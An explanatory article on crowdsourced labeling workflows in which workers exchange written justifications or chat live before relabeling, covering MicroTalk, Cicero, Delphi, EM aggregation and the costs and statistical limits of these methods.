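# Crowdsourcing workflows in which workers exchange justifications before relabeling

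## What problem are these workflows meant to solve?

In crowdsourcing, a requester (the person or organisation paying for the work) splits a large job into small tasks and offers them online to anyone who qualifies. Much of this work is labeling, in which a worker assigns an item, such as a sentence, comment or photograph, to a category. The requester then uses the labels to train a machine-learning system, moderate a website or answer a research question. Ordinarily, workers never learn what anyone else answered. Since 2016, computer scientists have also tried workflows in which a worker labels an item, writes a reason (the justification), reads the justification of someone who chose another label, and then keeps or changes their original label.

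The main experiments all ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. According to Kauffman (2026), *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, it opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon scheduled the platform to close permanently on September 30, 2026, so anyone repeating the experiments now has to find workers elsewhere.

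### How requesters usually buy labels

Any single worker may be careless or confused, so a requester normally has several workers label the same item separately and then combines their answers. Before combining them, the requester screens the workers by mixing in gold questions, whose answers are already known, and dismisses those who miss too many or gives their labels less weight. This catches a good deal of bad work, but Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) point out in *MicroTalk* that scammers build bots with databases of known gold questions, and that even the best workers make mistakes.

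The simplest way to combine the answers is majority vote, which takes the label most workers chose. It works if each worker is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. But it gives careful and careless workers equal weight, which is wasteful if the requester could tell them apart.

EM aggregation tries to find out without any gold questions. The method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who had patient records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody holds the true answer to check them against. Their model gives each worker $w$ a small table of probabilities $P_w(r \mid a)$, the chance that this worker responds $r$ when the true answer is $a$. If the tables were known, the probability of each possible answer to an item would follow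 from the responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$P(a \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) \;\propto\; P(a)\prod_{w=1}^{n} P_w(r_w \mid a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is how common the answer $a$ is overall. The product is justified by the model's main assumption, that workers err independently given the true answer, so once that answer is known, one worker's response gives no further information about another's.

Suppose two workers who are each right 60% of the time call a claim true, and a third who is right 90% of the time calls it false. If true and false claims are equally common, "true" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 and "false" gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The claim is therefore false with probability 0.8, even though the majority called it true.

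In practice nobody knows the tables. Finding the answers requires the workers' reliabilities, which can't be measured without the answers. Expectation maximization (EM) handles this by estimating each in turn. It starts from a guess at the answers, often the majority's, and computes each worker's table as if the guess were correct. It then puts those tables into the formula to get new probabilities for the answers, uses these to compute new tables, and repeats until the estimates settle.

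Dawid–Skene is an old method, but it is still in use. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) includes it and majority vote among its standard baselines. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to labels from two language models, using 400 human-labeled gold items to initialize the estimates.

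### Why more workers may not help

Let each worker be right about an item with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $n$ be odd. The majority is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$, a majority of five workers is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, which is the usual argument for paying for redundancy. With $p = 0.4$, adding workers makes the majority less accurate. A majority of five needs three, four or five right answers, which have probabilities of 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so it is right 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single worker. A majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

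EM aggregation has the same problem. It estimates workers' accuracy from how well they match the emerging consensus, so a worker who is alone in being right about a hard item loses weight. When there are two possible answers, swapping "true" and "false" on every item and changing every worker's error rates to match gives a second solution that fits the data equally well. Choosing between the two solutions therefore requires information from outside the data. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which writes out the binary model for three or more annotators, fixes in advance which solution to use. The choice usually rests on the assumption that workers are right more often than not, which is false for some items.

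More often, I'd guess a requester would say, the hard items sit among many easy ones.

Workers then get high reliability estimates from the easy items, and these estimates still apply when they all make the same mistake on a hard one. Because the formula assumes that workers err independently, it counts the shared mistake as several separate confirmations. If five workers with an estimated reliability of 80% make the same mistake, the formula gives odds of 4⁵, or roughly 1,000 to 1, in favor of the wrong answer.

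Later models also account for the difficulty of the item. In GLAD, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* uses for comparison, the chance of a right answer depends on both the worker's ability and the item's difficulty. But difficulty can only lower a competent worker's accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so the model can't represent an item that misleads most competent workers.

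### The LivedIn task

The standard test case for the new workflows is a labeling task called LivedIn. A worker reads a sentence and a claim that some person lived in some place, and decides whether the sentence supports the claim. Official guidelines settle the answer, and several of their rules run against intuition:

- Living somewhere means more than a visit, and working in a place does not count as living there. Nor does being born there.
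- Anyone who has held national office, served as an ambassador or played for a national sports team does count as having lived in that country. A city official does not count as having lived in the city, as Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019), in *Cicero*, note.
- The worker must infer the claim from the sentence alone, even if the worker happens to know that it is true, and must reject claims that are merely likely.

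Drapeau and colleagues asked workers to label whether Bush lived in the United States, using a sentence about the country's need to push for compromise, something "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, show little interest in doing." Every worker presumably knows that he did, but the sentence doesn't mention where he lived. The correct label is still "true". One worker gave a good justification, reasoning that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, and so must live in the country. This connects a clue in the sentence to the rule on national officials. A bad justification read, in full, "He was president." The label and the fact were right, but the justification didn't point a reader who doubted the label to any evidence in the sentence.

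Another worker argued that Bush might have led the country on the other side of the negotiations. Drapeau and colleagues quote this justification as typical of their accurate workers, who reasoned explicitly, but it leads to the wrong label. A reader who sees only this justification could easily find it careful and be misled.

The researchers chose 20 sentences for which earlier workers' labels had differed widely from the official ones. All 20 express the LivedIn relation, so every mistake was a "false" where the guidelines require "true". Workers who labeled them without seeing any arguments were right 58% of the time on average. If that chance had applied equally to every sentence, a majority vote of 25 workers would have been right about 79% of the time. Instead, accuracy stopped rising after three or four workers and never passed 65%, even with EM aggregation. The errors must have been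 concentrated in roughly a third of the sentences, where most workers were wrong and adding more workers only reinforced the mistake.

### Letting workers answer each other

When workers label independently, a minority with the right answer and a good reason for it cannot share that reason with the others. In these workflows, workers label an item, justify their label, read an opposing reason and then relabel. A worker who marked the Bush sentence "false" might read the argument about the secretary of state, check it against the rules and switch. Drapeau and colleagues reached 84% accuracy on their sentences this way. But a worker might equally have marked the sentence "true" and then read the argument about some other country, because nothing in the sequence guarantees that the opposing reason is the better one.

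The first difference between versions is whether workers read stored arguments or discuss the item live. In MicroTalk, a worker reads one justification written by an earlier worker and cannot reply. This is easy to arrange because the two workers don't need to be online at the same time, but the earlier worker cannot tailor the argument to the reader's particular mistake. Stored arguments also suit questions with two possible answers better than questions with ten, where the earlier worker would have to argue against nine alternatives without knowing which one the reader prefers. Chen and colleagues therefore pair workers who disagree in a live chat, for as many turns as they find useful. Either partner can end the conversation, and workers later meet new partners on the same item, which allows a minority view to spread.

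In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) used groups of three and two rounds of live discussion, an hour apart. Each full group had exactly one dissenter. Group size matters because a dissenter in a trio sees both the arguments and the fact of being outnumbered, whereas a disagreeing pair is evenly split.

A designer must also decide whether workers have to agree. None of these three workflows requires it. Schaekermann and colleagues went furthest in allowing disagreement. They let each worker privately give a final answer of "irresolvable", because they regard some disagreements as information worth keeping. They cite jury research in which requiring unanimity produced more conflict, more changes of mind and more confidence in the verdict. Their payments still gave workers some incentive to agree, with an extra 50 cents for each item on which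 the whole group gave the expert answer.

### Older versions of the idea

Experts exchanged written reasons long before crowdsourcing existed. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), written at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described a procedure for drawing a consensus from a panel through repeated questionnaires. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts that seven experts in the experiment estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further rounds the range was 167 to 360.

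*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes the developed form of the procedure. Respondents answer privately, and the organisers report back the median and the spread. Respondents far from the median must justify their estimates. The organisers circulate a summary of these justifications, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and then ask for revised answers. Respondents are anonymous because studies of committees had found that the person who talked most swayed the group, and that members' influence had no significant link to their competence. The group's answer is the final median, and the procedure does not aim for unanimity.

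People who label text for language research adopted discussion separately. In 1999, Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara had four judges label 504 sentences and clauses from the *Wall Street Journal* as subjective or objective (*Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications*). They estimated the best label for each item with a statistical model that makes the same independence assumption as Dawid–Skene, then showed the judges where their labels differed from the estimates. Three of the judges discussed the differences. The judges' objections led to changes in 22 labels, and the team rewrote the instructions before everyone labeled a second set.

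Between the two sets, agreement between two of the judges who had talked rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The fourth judge, who had missed the discussion for practical reasons, showed little change, although all four worked from the new instructions. Wiebe and colleagues took this as a sign that the discussion mattered. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one person who was not randomly assigned to miss the discussion, and it measures agreement, not correctness against an outside standard.

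Drapeau and colleagues cite a more familiar model, Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about the contents of an article. With MicroTalk, they tried to fit that kind of argument into tasks that pay five cents each.

### Moral items have no answer key

For LivedIn, the guidelines decide who is right. Workers can follow the same steps when an item asks whether a man did wrong by breaking a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger. They can label it, justify the label, read an opposing reason and relabel, but the requester has no correct answers to compare the results with. Even if moral questions have true answers, nobody can produce an answer key that the disputants would accept.

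Many of the usual quality-control methods then no longer work as intended. Gold questions can still show whether a worker has read the item, but they can't screen for moral accuracy. EM aggregation will still return an answer because, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) observes, the Dawid–Skene model assumes a single true class for each item and treats every response as a noisy signal of it. If workers split 60 to 40 over the broken promise, the model must treat at least one side as error, even though the split may be the most informative part of the data.

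The exchange of reasons also becomes harder to evaluate. For the Bush sentence, a researcher can count how many workers an argument moved to the right label and how many it moved to the wrong one, but for the broken promise, the researcher can count only how many workers moved. Dalkey met the same limit with long-range forecasts, which nobody could check at the time. In such cases, he wrote, "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise."

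## How does a single exchange of arguments work, and what does it gain?

MicroTalk's exchange is one-shot, since workers cannot reply to the stored argument they read. Drapeau and colleagues built it from three small tasks at five cents each. In the Assess task, a worker labels the claim true or false. In Justify, the same worker explains that label in a text box with no length limit. In Reconsider, the worker reads a justification for the opposite label and gives a final answer.

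The researchers had first tried a stricter Justify task, in which workers had to cite numbered rules from the guidelines. It proved cumbersome, and they went back to free text.

Workers first study the LivedIn rules and answer five gold questions, and only those who get at least three right can continue. They can then earn an extra five cents for a good justification and another five for a right answer in the Reconsider task. The second bonus gives workers some reason to change a label they have just defended in writing.

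### The procedure for one sentence

For each sentence, the software keeps a running total of what it has spent and two slots for stored justifications, one for "true" and one for "false". Both slots start empty. While the total is below the budget, the software admits one more worker and goes through these steps:

1. The worker does an Assess task.
2. If the slot for the worker's label is empty, the worker also does a Justify task, and the software stores the text in that slot.
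3. If the slot for the opposite label holds a justification, the worker reads it in a Reconsider task. The label given there replaces the worker's earlier one.
4. If a worker who has just written a justification changes sides in step 3, the software deletes that justification.

Each task adds its price to the total. The software checks the budget only before admitting a new worker, so the last worker can push spending slightly over budget. The software then combines the workers' final labels by majority vote or by EM aggregation across all the sentences.

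Drapeau and colleagues delete a worker's justification in step 4 if the worker changes sides, because such a worker was evidently not very confident in their own reasoning. This is sensible if workers are usually persuaded by the better argument, but the rule also deletes a good argument when its writer is persuaded by a bad one.

The order in which workers arrive therefore matters a lot. The first worker sees no opposing argument, because none exists yet, so the software stores that worker's reasons untested. The first worker to disagree must still disagree after reading those reasons, or the dissenting argument is lost. Once each side has a justification that its writer has stood by, the software replaces neither, even if they are poor, and every later worker reads the same justification from the opposing side.

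Exchanging arguments could violate EM aggregation's assumption that workers' errors are independent, because workers who read the same bad argument may well make the same mistake.

### Asking for reasons early or late

The proactive procedure above collects a justification from the first worker, before anyone has disagreed. A lazy version would wait for the first disagreement before asking for any. Drapeau and colleagues compare the two on a sentence that five successive workers initially label true, true, false, false, true.

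| Worker | First label | Tasks, proactive | Tasks, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | Assess, Justify | Assess |
| 2 | T | Assess | Assess |
| 3 | F | Assess, Justify, Reconsider | Assess, Justify |
| 4 | F | Assess, Reconsider | Assess |
| 5 | T | Assess, Reconsider | Assess, Justify, Reconsider |
| Total | | 10 | 8 |

The lazy version uses two fewer tasks than the proactive version, but only one worker gets to reconsider, compared with three. Workers 3 and 4 can't reconsider because nobody has yet written a reason for "true". To reach three Reconsider tasks, the lazy version needs two more workers and 12 tasks in all. At five cents a task, three reconsidered labels cost 50 cents in the proactive version and 60 cents in the lazy version, before any bonuses.

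The proactive count assumes that worker 3 sticks to "false". If worker 3 instead switches to "true" after reading the argument for it, the software deletes worker 3's justification, and worker 4 has to write a new one. If worker 4 also switches, worker 5 has nothing to reconsider, and the sentence ends with five votes for "true" and no remaining argument for "false". This also takes ten tasks. The outcome is good if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, the exchange has converted both workers who were right.

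When all five workers agree from the start, the proactive version takes six tasks and the lazy one five. Drapeau and colleagues chose the proactive version because it never wastes more than one task per sentence. That was clearly right for their sentences, which they had picked for being hard, but it is less clearly right for an ordinary job. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) had workers label 10,000 news sentences for relations between people and places, and two workers agreed 88% of the time on average. With so little disagreement, most of the early justifications would go unread, and each unread one adds a fifth to the cost of labeling a sentence with five workers.

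### What individual workers gained

Before running the full procedure, Drapeau and colleagues used ten of their 20 sentences to test whether arguments help individual workers. One group of 51 workers did only Assess tasks. Another group of 116 did all three tasks on every sentence, with opposing arguments taken from an earlier run of the experiment. The researchers chose arguments written by the workers in that run who had labeled the other sentences most accurately. A requester without an answer key would have to use gold questions to identify accurate workers.

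Workers who did all three tasks were right 71% of the time after reconsidering, compared with 59% for workers who only assessed. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0003) and means about one more correct label per worker over ten sentences.

More than half of this difference existed before anyone reconsidered a label. The first labels of the workers who did all three tasks were already right 66% of the time, seven percentage points above the other group's (p = 0.022). Drapeau and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the act of justifying, which can only have helped indirectly, because workers gave these labels in the Assess task, before they had justified anything about the sentence. Workers who know that they will have to explain a label may read more carefully, and by the second sentence they label, they have also written one argument and read another, both about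 the same few rules.

The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people. Writing ten explanations is tedious, and careless workers may be the first to give up. The dropout rates did not differ significantly, but Drapeau and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a selection effect. They also say further experiments are needed to tell whether justifying, reconsidering or the combination caused the gain.

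The same workers improved by five points, from 66% to 71%, after they read an opposing argument. This five-point gain is the best estimate of what reading the argument adds, and it is less than half of the 12-point figure. Chen and colleagues later found a similar within-worker gain of 6.8 points when they reran MicroTalk as a comparison for live discussion.

The abstract of *MicroTalk* gives a larger number, a 20% improvement for individual workers, which a reader could easily take to mean 20 percentage points for the average worker. The number could come from either of two results. A rise from 59% to 71% is a relative increase of 20%, and this reading fits the abstract's next claim, that restricting attention to workers with complex explanations "improves accuracy even more." The paper's conclusion also reports a rise of 20 points, from 58% to 78%, but only for "discerning workers", whose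 justifications on the gold questions scored as complex on a readability formula.

Even for this subset, 20 points overstates the effect of the exchange. The 58% comes from other workers, who labeled all 20 sentences without arguments. The discerning workers' own first labels, on ten sentences, were right 63% of the time, so they gained 15 points by reconsidering. The conclusion also wrongly describes discerning workers as the source of the arguments. They were the readers, whom the researchers selected after the experiment, and workers outside the subset wrote most of the arguments they read.

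### The full procedure on a fixed budget

A requester who pays for justifications could spend that money on more labels instead. In their final experiment, Drapeau and colleagues therefore compared MicroTalk with Simply Ask, a workflow in which workers only assess, and gave both the same budget per sentence. They used all 20 sentences, with 37 workers in MicroTalk and 68 in Simply Ask. The median worker took 25 minutes to finish the sentences in MicroTalk and 15 minutes in Simply Ask.

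At 40 cents per sentence, the budget pays for eight labels in Simply Ask. In MicroTalk, it pays for eight tasks, which only four workers complete when a sentence's first labels are T, T, F, F. At this budget, MicroTalk reached 77% accuracy, and Simply Ask with EM aggregation reached 64%. MicroTalk's best result was 84%, also with EM. Simply Ask stayed at about 64% with EM and 58% with majority vote, which is no better than its average worker.

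These MicroTalk figures include only workers who passed the filter for discerning workers. At 30 cents, MicroTalk without the filter did about as well as Simply Ask with six workers. Simply Ask could not use the filter, but it would probably have made little difference there, because it hardly affects the accuracy of first labels. The filter seems to select workers who respond well to arguments, and much of MicroTalk's advantage at a given price depends on finding them.

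The researchers ran each workflow once, then simulated each budget by drawing workers in random order from those who had taken part until the budget ran out. They did this 1,000 times per budget and averaged the results. This is a fair way to estimate what a smaller crowd would have done when workers label independently, but it works less well for MicroTalk, where what a worker read depended on who had come before. The researchers shuffled only the workers who arrived after the first disagreement, and the arguments those workers had read stayed the same in every simulation. The simulations therefore can't measure how much the result would change if a different person had arrived first and left a worse argument for later workers to read.

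The simulations end at 120 cents because by then they have used every discerning worker in the pool. On a disputed sentence, 120 cents pays for 24 tasks, or about a dozen workers. Near that budget, all 1,000 runs use almost the same dozen people in a different order, so their results will be similar even if another dozen workers would give different ones.

A more basic limit is that the comparison used only 20 sentences, so the difference between 64% and 84% amounts to four sentences. Four is a lot when the majority was initially wrong on only about seven, and MicroTalk did correct mistakes that extra votes had not. But a few unusually good stored arguments could account for most of the difference.

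### Every right answer was "true"

The way Drapeau and colleagues chose their sentences raises a more serious problem. They started from Liu and colleagues' data, in which workers had marked five relations between a person and a place: birth, death, residence, nationality and travel. They ranked the sentences by the average number of relations that workers had marked wrongly. Of the 25 hardest sentences, they kept only the 20 that expressed the LivedIn relation.

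Every correct label was "true", so accuracy was the share of workers who answered "true", and a worker who marked everything "true" without reading would have scored 100%. Accuracy rose from 59% to 71% when workers exchanged arguments. Anything that made workers more willing to answer "true" would have produced the same rise, even if they were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the data also included an equal number of sentences that do not express the relation, and workers who only assess got 85% of those right. Their average accuracy over both kinds would be 72%. If the exchange made workers 12 points more likely to say "true" on every sentence, accuracy would rise from 59% to 71% on the true claims and fall from 85% to 73% on the false ones. The average would still be 72%, so the requester would have paid extra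 for workers who were more lenient but no more accurate overall.

There is some reason to suspect such a shift. Workers who have learned too well to reject claims that are only likely will also reject claims that the sentence supports, such as the one about Bush and his secretary of state. That would explain why so many of the hardest sentences were missed positives. Reading a few arguments for "true" might correct this overcaution, but it might equally lead workers to conclude wrongly that a man lives in a city because he works there.

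The choice of arguments in the individual experiment also favored "true". Every right answer was "true", so choosing arguments by the most accurate writers meant choosing writers who said "true" most often.

Still, one simple kind of drift can't explain the gain from reconsidering. Workers might change their label just because they have been told that someone disagrees. Let $a$ be accuracy before reconsidering, $c$ the share of wrong workers who switch to the right label (the correction rate) and $m$ the share of right workers who switch to the wrong one (the misleading rate). If everyone reads an opposing argument, accuracy changes by

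$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,m$$

With $a = 0.66$, about twice as many workers start out right as wrong. If a fifth of each group had switched, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to about 60%. It rose to 71%, so the wrong workers must have switched at more than twice the rate of the right ones. For example, if 10% of the right workers switched, about 34% of the wrong ones must have switched too.

Arguments for "true" were therefore more persuasive than arguments for "false", at least on these sentences. This may be because they were correct. But it may also be because an argument for "true" can cite something in the sentence, while an argument for "false" can often only say that something is missing. If the second explanation is right, arguments for "true" would also tend to win where the claim is false, and only sentences of that kind could distinguish the two explanations. The five that the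 researchers dropped would have provided some evidence, though five is very few.

The comparison between workflows still holds despite the choice of sentences, because both groups of workers labeled the same ones. Something about the exchange, or about who stayed to complete it, led to more of the labels that the guidelines require. That is useful to a requester whose main problem is missed positives. The experiments don't show whether the exchange improves accuracy on a normal mixture of true and false claims. Chen and colleagues' later rerun doesn't settle this either, since 20 of its 23 sentences were the same.

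### Showing both sides first

In an early prototype, Drapeau and colleagues tried to prevent mistakes rather than correct them later, by showing workers an argument for each label before their first answer. These workers were no more likely to choose the right label. The researchers dropped the idea and did not report figures for it.

A larger test with much harder material also failed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. The writers backed their arguments with short quotations from the passage and earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer. The researchers then gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers two possible answers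 to a question and 90 seconds with the passage. Sometimes the workers also saw the quotations for both answers, either alone or with the arguments.

Workers were least accurate when they saw only the passage and most accurate when they also saw the quoted evidence, but not the two people's interpretations of it. Workers who said they had read these arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

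The conditions differed from MicroTalk's in two major ways. A LivedIn worker can read the whole sentence and check an argument against it in a few seconds, but 90 seconds is too short to check one against a 5,000-word story. Also, the people who wrote wrong arguments were trying to mislead, whereas a MicroTalk worker who defends a wrong label normally believes it. Either difference could explain why arguments helped in MicroTalk but not here.

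It may also help to have workers label the sentence before they see any arguments. A worker who labels first has to work out their own reading, and can then compare the opposing argument with it. A worker who starts with two competing arguments can simply pick the one that sounds better. This would explain why the prototype failed, but it remains a guess, because Drapeau and colleagues did not compare the two orders using the same sentences and arguments.

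Parrish and colleagues suspected a different cause. Their writers had argued without seeing the other side's case, so they could not rebut it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Readers were about as accurate with the arguments as without them, so the lack of rebuttals cannot have been the only problem.

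## What does live discussion add, and at what cost?

The readers in Parrish and colleagues' follow-up saw two writers rebut each other, but they could not raise their own doubts with either writer. In Cicero, Chen and colleagues' system for live discussion, a partner can ask a worker questions to find out where they went wrong. For example, a worker who marks the Bush sentence "false" might have overlooked the secretary of state, or might have noticed her but forgotten the rule about national officials.

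### How Cicero pairs workers

Workers who pass the training enter a pool, and the software gives them one of two kinds of task. In an assess task, a worker answers a question alone and usually justifies the answer. In a discussion task, two workers talk about a question they have both answered. The software may start a discussion only if their current answers conflict and they have never discussed that question with each other.

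The ban on repeat pairings guarantees that the process ends. Ten workers form only 45 pairs, so they can have at most 45 discussions about one question, even if nobody changes their mind. In practice they stop much sooner, because workers who come to agree no longer qualify as a pair. The software doesn't fix partners in advance, so it can also handle workers who arrive late or leave early.

The discussion happens in an ordinary chat window, with the question and both workers' answers at the top. For LivedIn, the two written justifications appear as the opening messages. The workers stay anonymous, and either can end the chat by indicating that they have agreed or never will. Chen and colleagues first tried threaded posts and a two-column list of pros and cons, but both were cumbersome in pilots.

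In the pilots, arguments that cited the guidelines were more persuasive, but workers cited the guidelines in so many ways that they often confused each other. The researchers therefore reorganised the LivedIn guidelines into five rules, each with a short name. A worker could then argue that "NonCountry" applied because Louisiana isn't a country, and the partner could look up the rule.

### Training workers to argue

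In training, an interactive tutorial introduces the rules one at a time and asks a question about each. Workers then take a quiz, and those who fail it twice have to leave. For LivedIn, workers also practise judging justifications. They label a sample sentence and choose the best justification from a list in which each wrong option has a typical flaw, such as citing no rule, misapplying one or inferring too much from the sentence. The feedback is an argument from the rules, so workers have seen a good counter-argument before they meet their first partner.

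Chen and colleagues also tried MicroTalk's filter for "discerning workers" in a pilot and found that it excluded many people without improving the quality of the work. They give no figures, but the result raises doubts about MicroTalk, because much of its advantage at a given price depended on that filter.

### The comparison on LivedIn

The main experiment used 23 LivedIn sentences, 20 of them from MicroTalk. Chen and colleagues split the sentences into batches of seven, eight and eight to limit how long workers waited for each other, and 9, 16 and 13 workers discussed the respective batches. Another 12 workers used a reimplementation of MicroTalk's one-shot exchange on all 23 sentences. Both groups received the training and labeled all their sentences before any exchange began.

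Live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and the one-shot exchange raised it by 6.8 (p = 0.0143). The accuracy of the groups' first labels did not differ significantly, but with so few workers a test could easily miss a moderate difference.

When two workers disagree about a true-or-false label, one of them is right, so a discussion adds a correct label only if both end up right and loses one only if both end up wrong. The 38 workers gave about 295 labels, so the 16.7-point gain amounts to about 49 more correct labels from 147 discussions. At least about a third of the discussions must therefore have ended with both workers on the right answer.

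I'd put less weight on the p-value, a statistician might object, and with good reason.

The t-test treats every worker as a separate observation, but workers in the same batch talked to each other, and one persuasive worker with the right answer could have raised the scores of several others. The 12 one-shot workers were not independent either, since they read the same few stored justifications. If the first workers to arrive had written better justifications, the 6.8 might have been much higher.

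The two groups also differed in ways besides the ability to reply. Live workers justified every label, while one-shot workers wrote a justification only when no one else had chosen their label. Live workers also had more opportunities to reconsider, averaging 7.7 discussions each, or about one per sentence. One-shot workers read 16.8 opposing justifications over 23 sentences, or 0.73 per sentence. Dividing each gain by these rates gives about 17 points per discussion and 9 per stored justification, so the advantage of live discussion shrinks but does not disappear. Because at least 20 of the 23 right answers were "true", workers who became more willing to answer "true" would also appear more accurate, as they would in MicroTalk.

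When the researchers combined the workers' labels with EM aggregation, live discussion scored about five percentage points higher, a difference of roughly one sentence out of 23.

### Ten possible answers

When a question has ten possible answers, a stored justification that rules out the other nine will be long, and most of it will be irrelevant to any one reader. The requester could instead store a separate argument for each answer against each alternative, but ten answers would require 90 arguments, compared with two for a true-or-false question. Two people in a live discussion only need to explain why they prefer their own answer to the other person's.

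Chen and colleagues tested this on a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. The worker sees a list of candidate words and must pick the one related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a training example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". "Business" goes with "suit" but also with "corporation". "Knot" goes with "tie", but a knot is a unit of speed. The answer is "card", since cards come in suits. The real questions had seven to ten candidates.

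Twelve workers answered seven of these questions, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% (56 of 84 answers) to 98.8% (83 of 84) after discussion.

This result is striking, but the experiment had no comparison group. Chen and colleagues considered a one-shot version infeasible for the reasons above, but they could still have asked some workers to answer again after a pause, or shown them a partner's answer without letting them talk. Learning that someone else chose "card" may be enough to make a worker recheck the clues and notice that "knot" doesn't fit. A stored justification that gave only the case for "card", without ruling out every alternative, might also have worked well enough.

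The task also suited discussion unusually well. The researchers wrote each question to have one best answer and checked that expert testers all agreed on it, so a worker who hears the right explanation can usually recognize it. Workers earned 20 cents for each correct answer and another 25 cents for ending a discussion with the correct answer, while the LivedIn workers had no such bonuses.

### What the workers wrote

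LivedIn discussions averaged 7.5 messages, with a median of five, not counting the two justifications that opened the chat. Codenames discussions averaged 8.3, with a median of seven. Longer discussions were more likely to end on the right answer in Codenames, but length made no significant difference in LivedIn.

Chen and colleagues read all 185 transcripts and marked four ways of arguing. The table shows how often each one appeared in discussions where both workers ended up with the right answer.

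| What a worker did | LivedIn | Codenames |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason why the partner's answer was wrong | 42% | 59% |
| Asked the partner to explain or clarify | 25% | 35% |
| Answered the partner's explanation with a counter-argument | 34% | 14% |
| Used something learned in an earlier discussion | 16% | 10% |

A worker can't do these things with a stored justification, apart from privately objecting to it. Questions may have been rarer in LivedIn because the partners had already read each other's justifications. But the table can't show whether refuting or questioning a partner leads to the right answer, because it leaves out the discussions that ended badly. For example, workers used rule names in 75% of the discussions that ended on the right answer, but they also used them in 70% of all discussions, and there was no significant link between citing a rule and reaching agreement.

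The researchers also classified why workers changed their answers. In LivedIn, they attributed 79% of changes to a convincing argument, 18% to learning more about the task's rules and 3% to agreeing on what a concept in the question meant. In Codenames, the figures were 55%, 17% and 28%. LivedIn workers were still teaching each other the rules after a tutorial and a quiz, so a requester might be able to get some of that benefit more cheaply by writing clearer instructions.

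### Whether workers do better afterwards

Many pilot workers said they understood the task much better after discussing it. If so, the cost of a discussion might be spread over many later items. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave workers new questions to answer alone, four for LivedIn and one for Codenames.

On the LivedIn questions, workers were right 66.7% of the time with no exchange, 69.3% after the one-shot exchange and 73.9% after live discussion. On the Codenames question, they were right 46.7% of the time without discussion and 52.0% with it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The order is what we would expect if workers learned something, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect, and a single Codenames question is very little evidence.

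A much larger experiment from the same period suggests that live discussion has no lasting benefit. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers tell huskies from malamutes (388 workers), read license plates (382) or transcribe short audio clips (250). Each worker did four items alone and two with a partner. For the paired items, both workers answered separately, saw each other's answers, chatted for two minutes and answered again. The paired items came first in half of the design and last in the other half. Workers did not know the order in advance, so those who disliked chatting had no reason to leave one version more than the other.

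On the first two items, workers who could talk made significantly fewer errors in all three tasks. For the dog photographs, a majority vote of workers who had answered alone was wrong on about 20% of the images, and discussion cut this to about 10%. Ho and Yin matched workers as they arrived, without checking whether they disagreed, so discussion seems to help even when partners aren't chosen because they disagree. But on the middle two items, which everyone did alone, workers who had already talked to a partner did no better than those who had not. In a follow-up on estimating the nutrition in meals, workers improved on later items only when the items involved related concepts and an expert had given feedback after the discussion, an improvement Ho and Yin attribute to the feedback.

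A requester should therefore expect to pay for discussion again on each new item.

### Working out the price

A live discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a stored justification and relabeling. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for a partner to reply. Discussion times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 235 seconds. Chen and colleagues paid workers 50 cents per discussion and five cents per one-shot reconsideration.

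The table combines these figures with the number of exchanges per worker. It covers only the exchanges and excludes the time and pay for training, first labels and written justifications.

| LivedIn | Live discussion | One-shot exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per worker (average) | 7.8 | 23 |
| Exchanges per worker | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Exchange time per sentence, per worker | 224 seconds | 10 seconds |
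| Gain in accuracy | 16.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Gain per minute of exchange time | 4.5 points | 41 points |
| Worker time per additional right label | 22 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Pay per additional right label | $2.97 | $0.54 |

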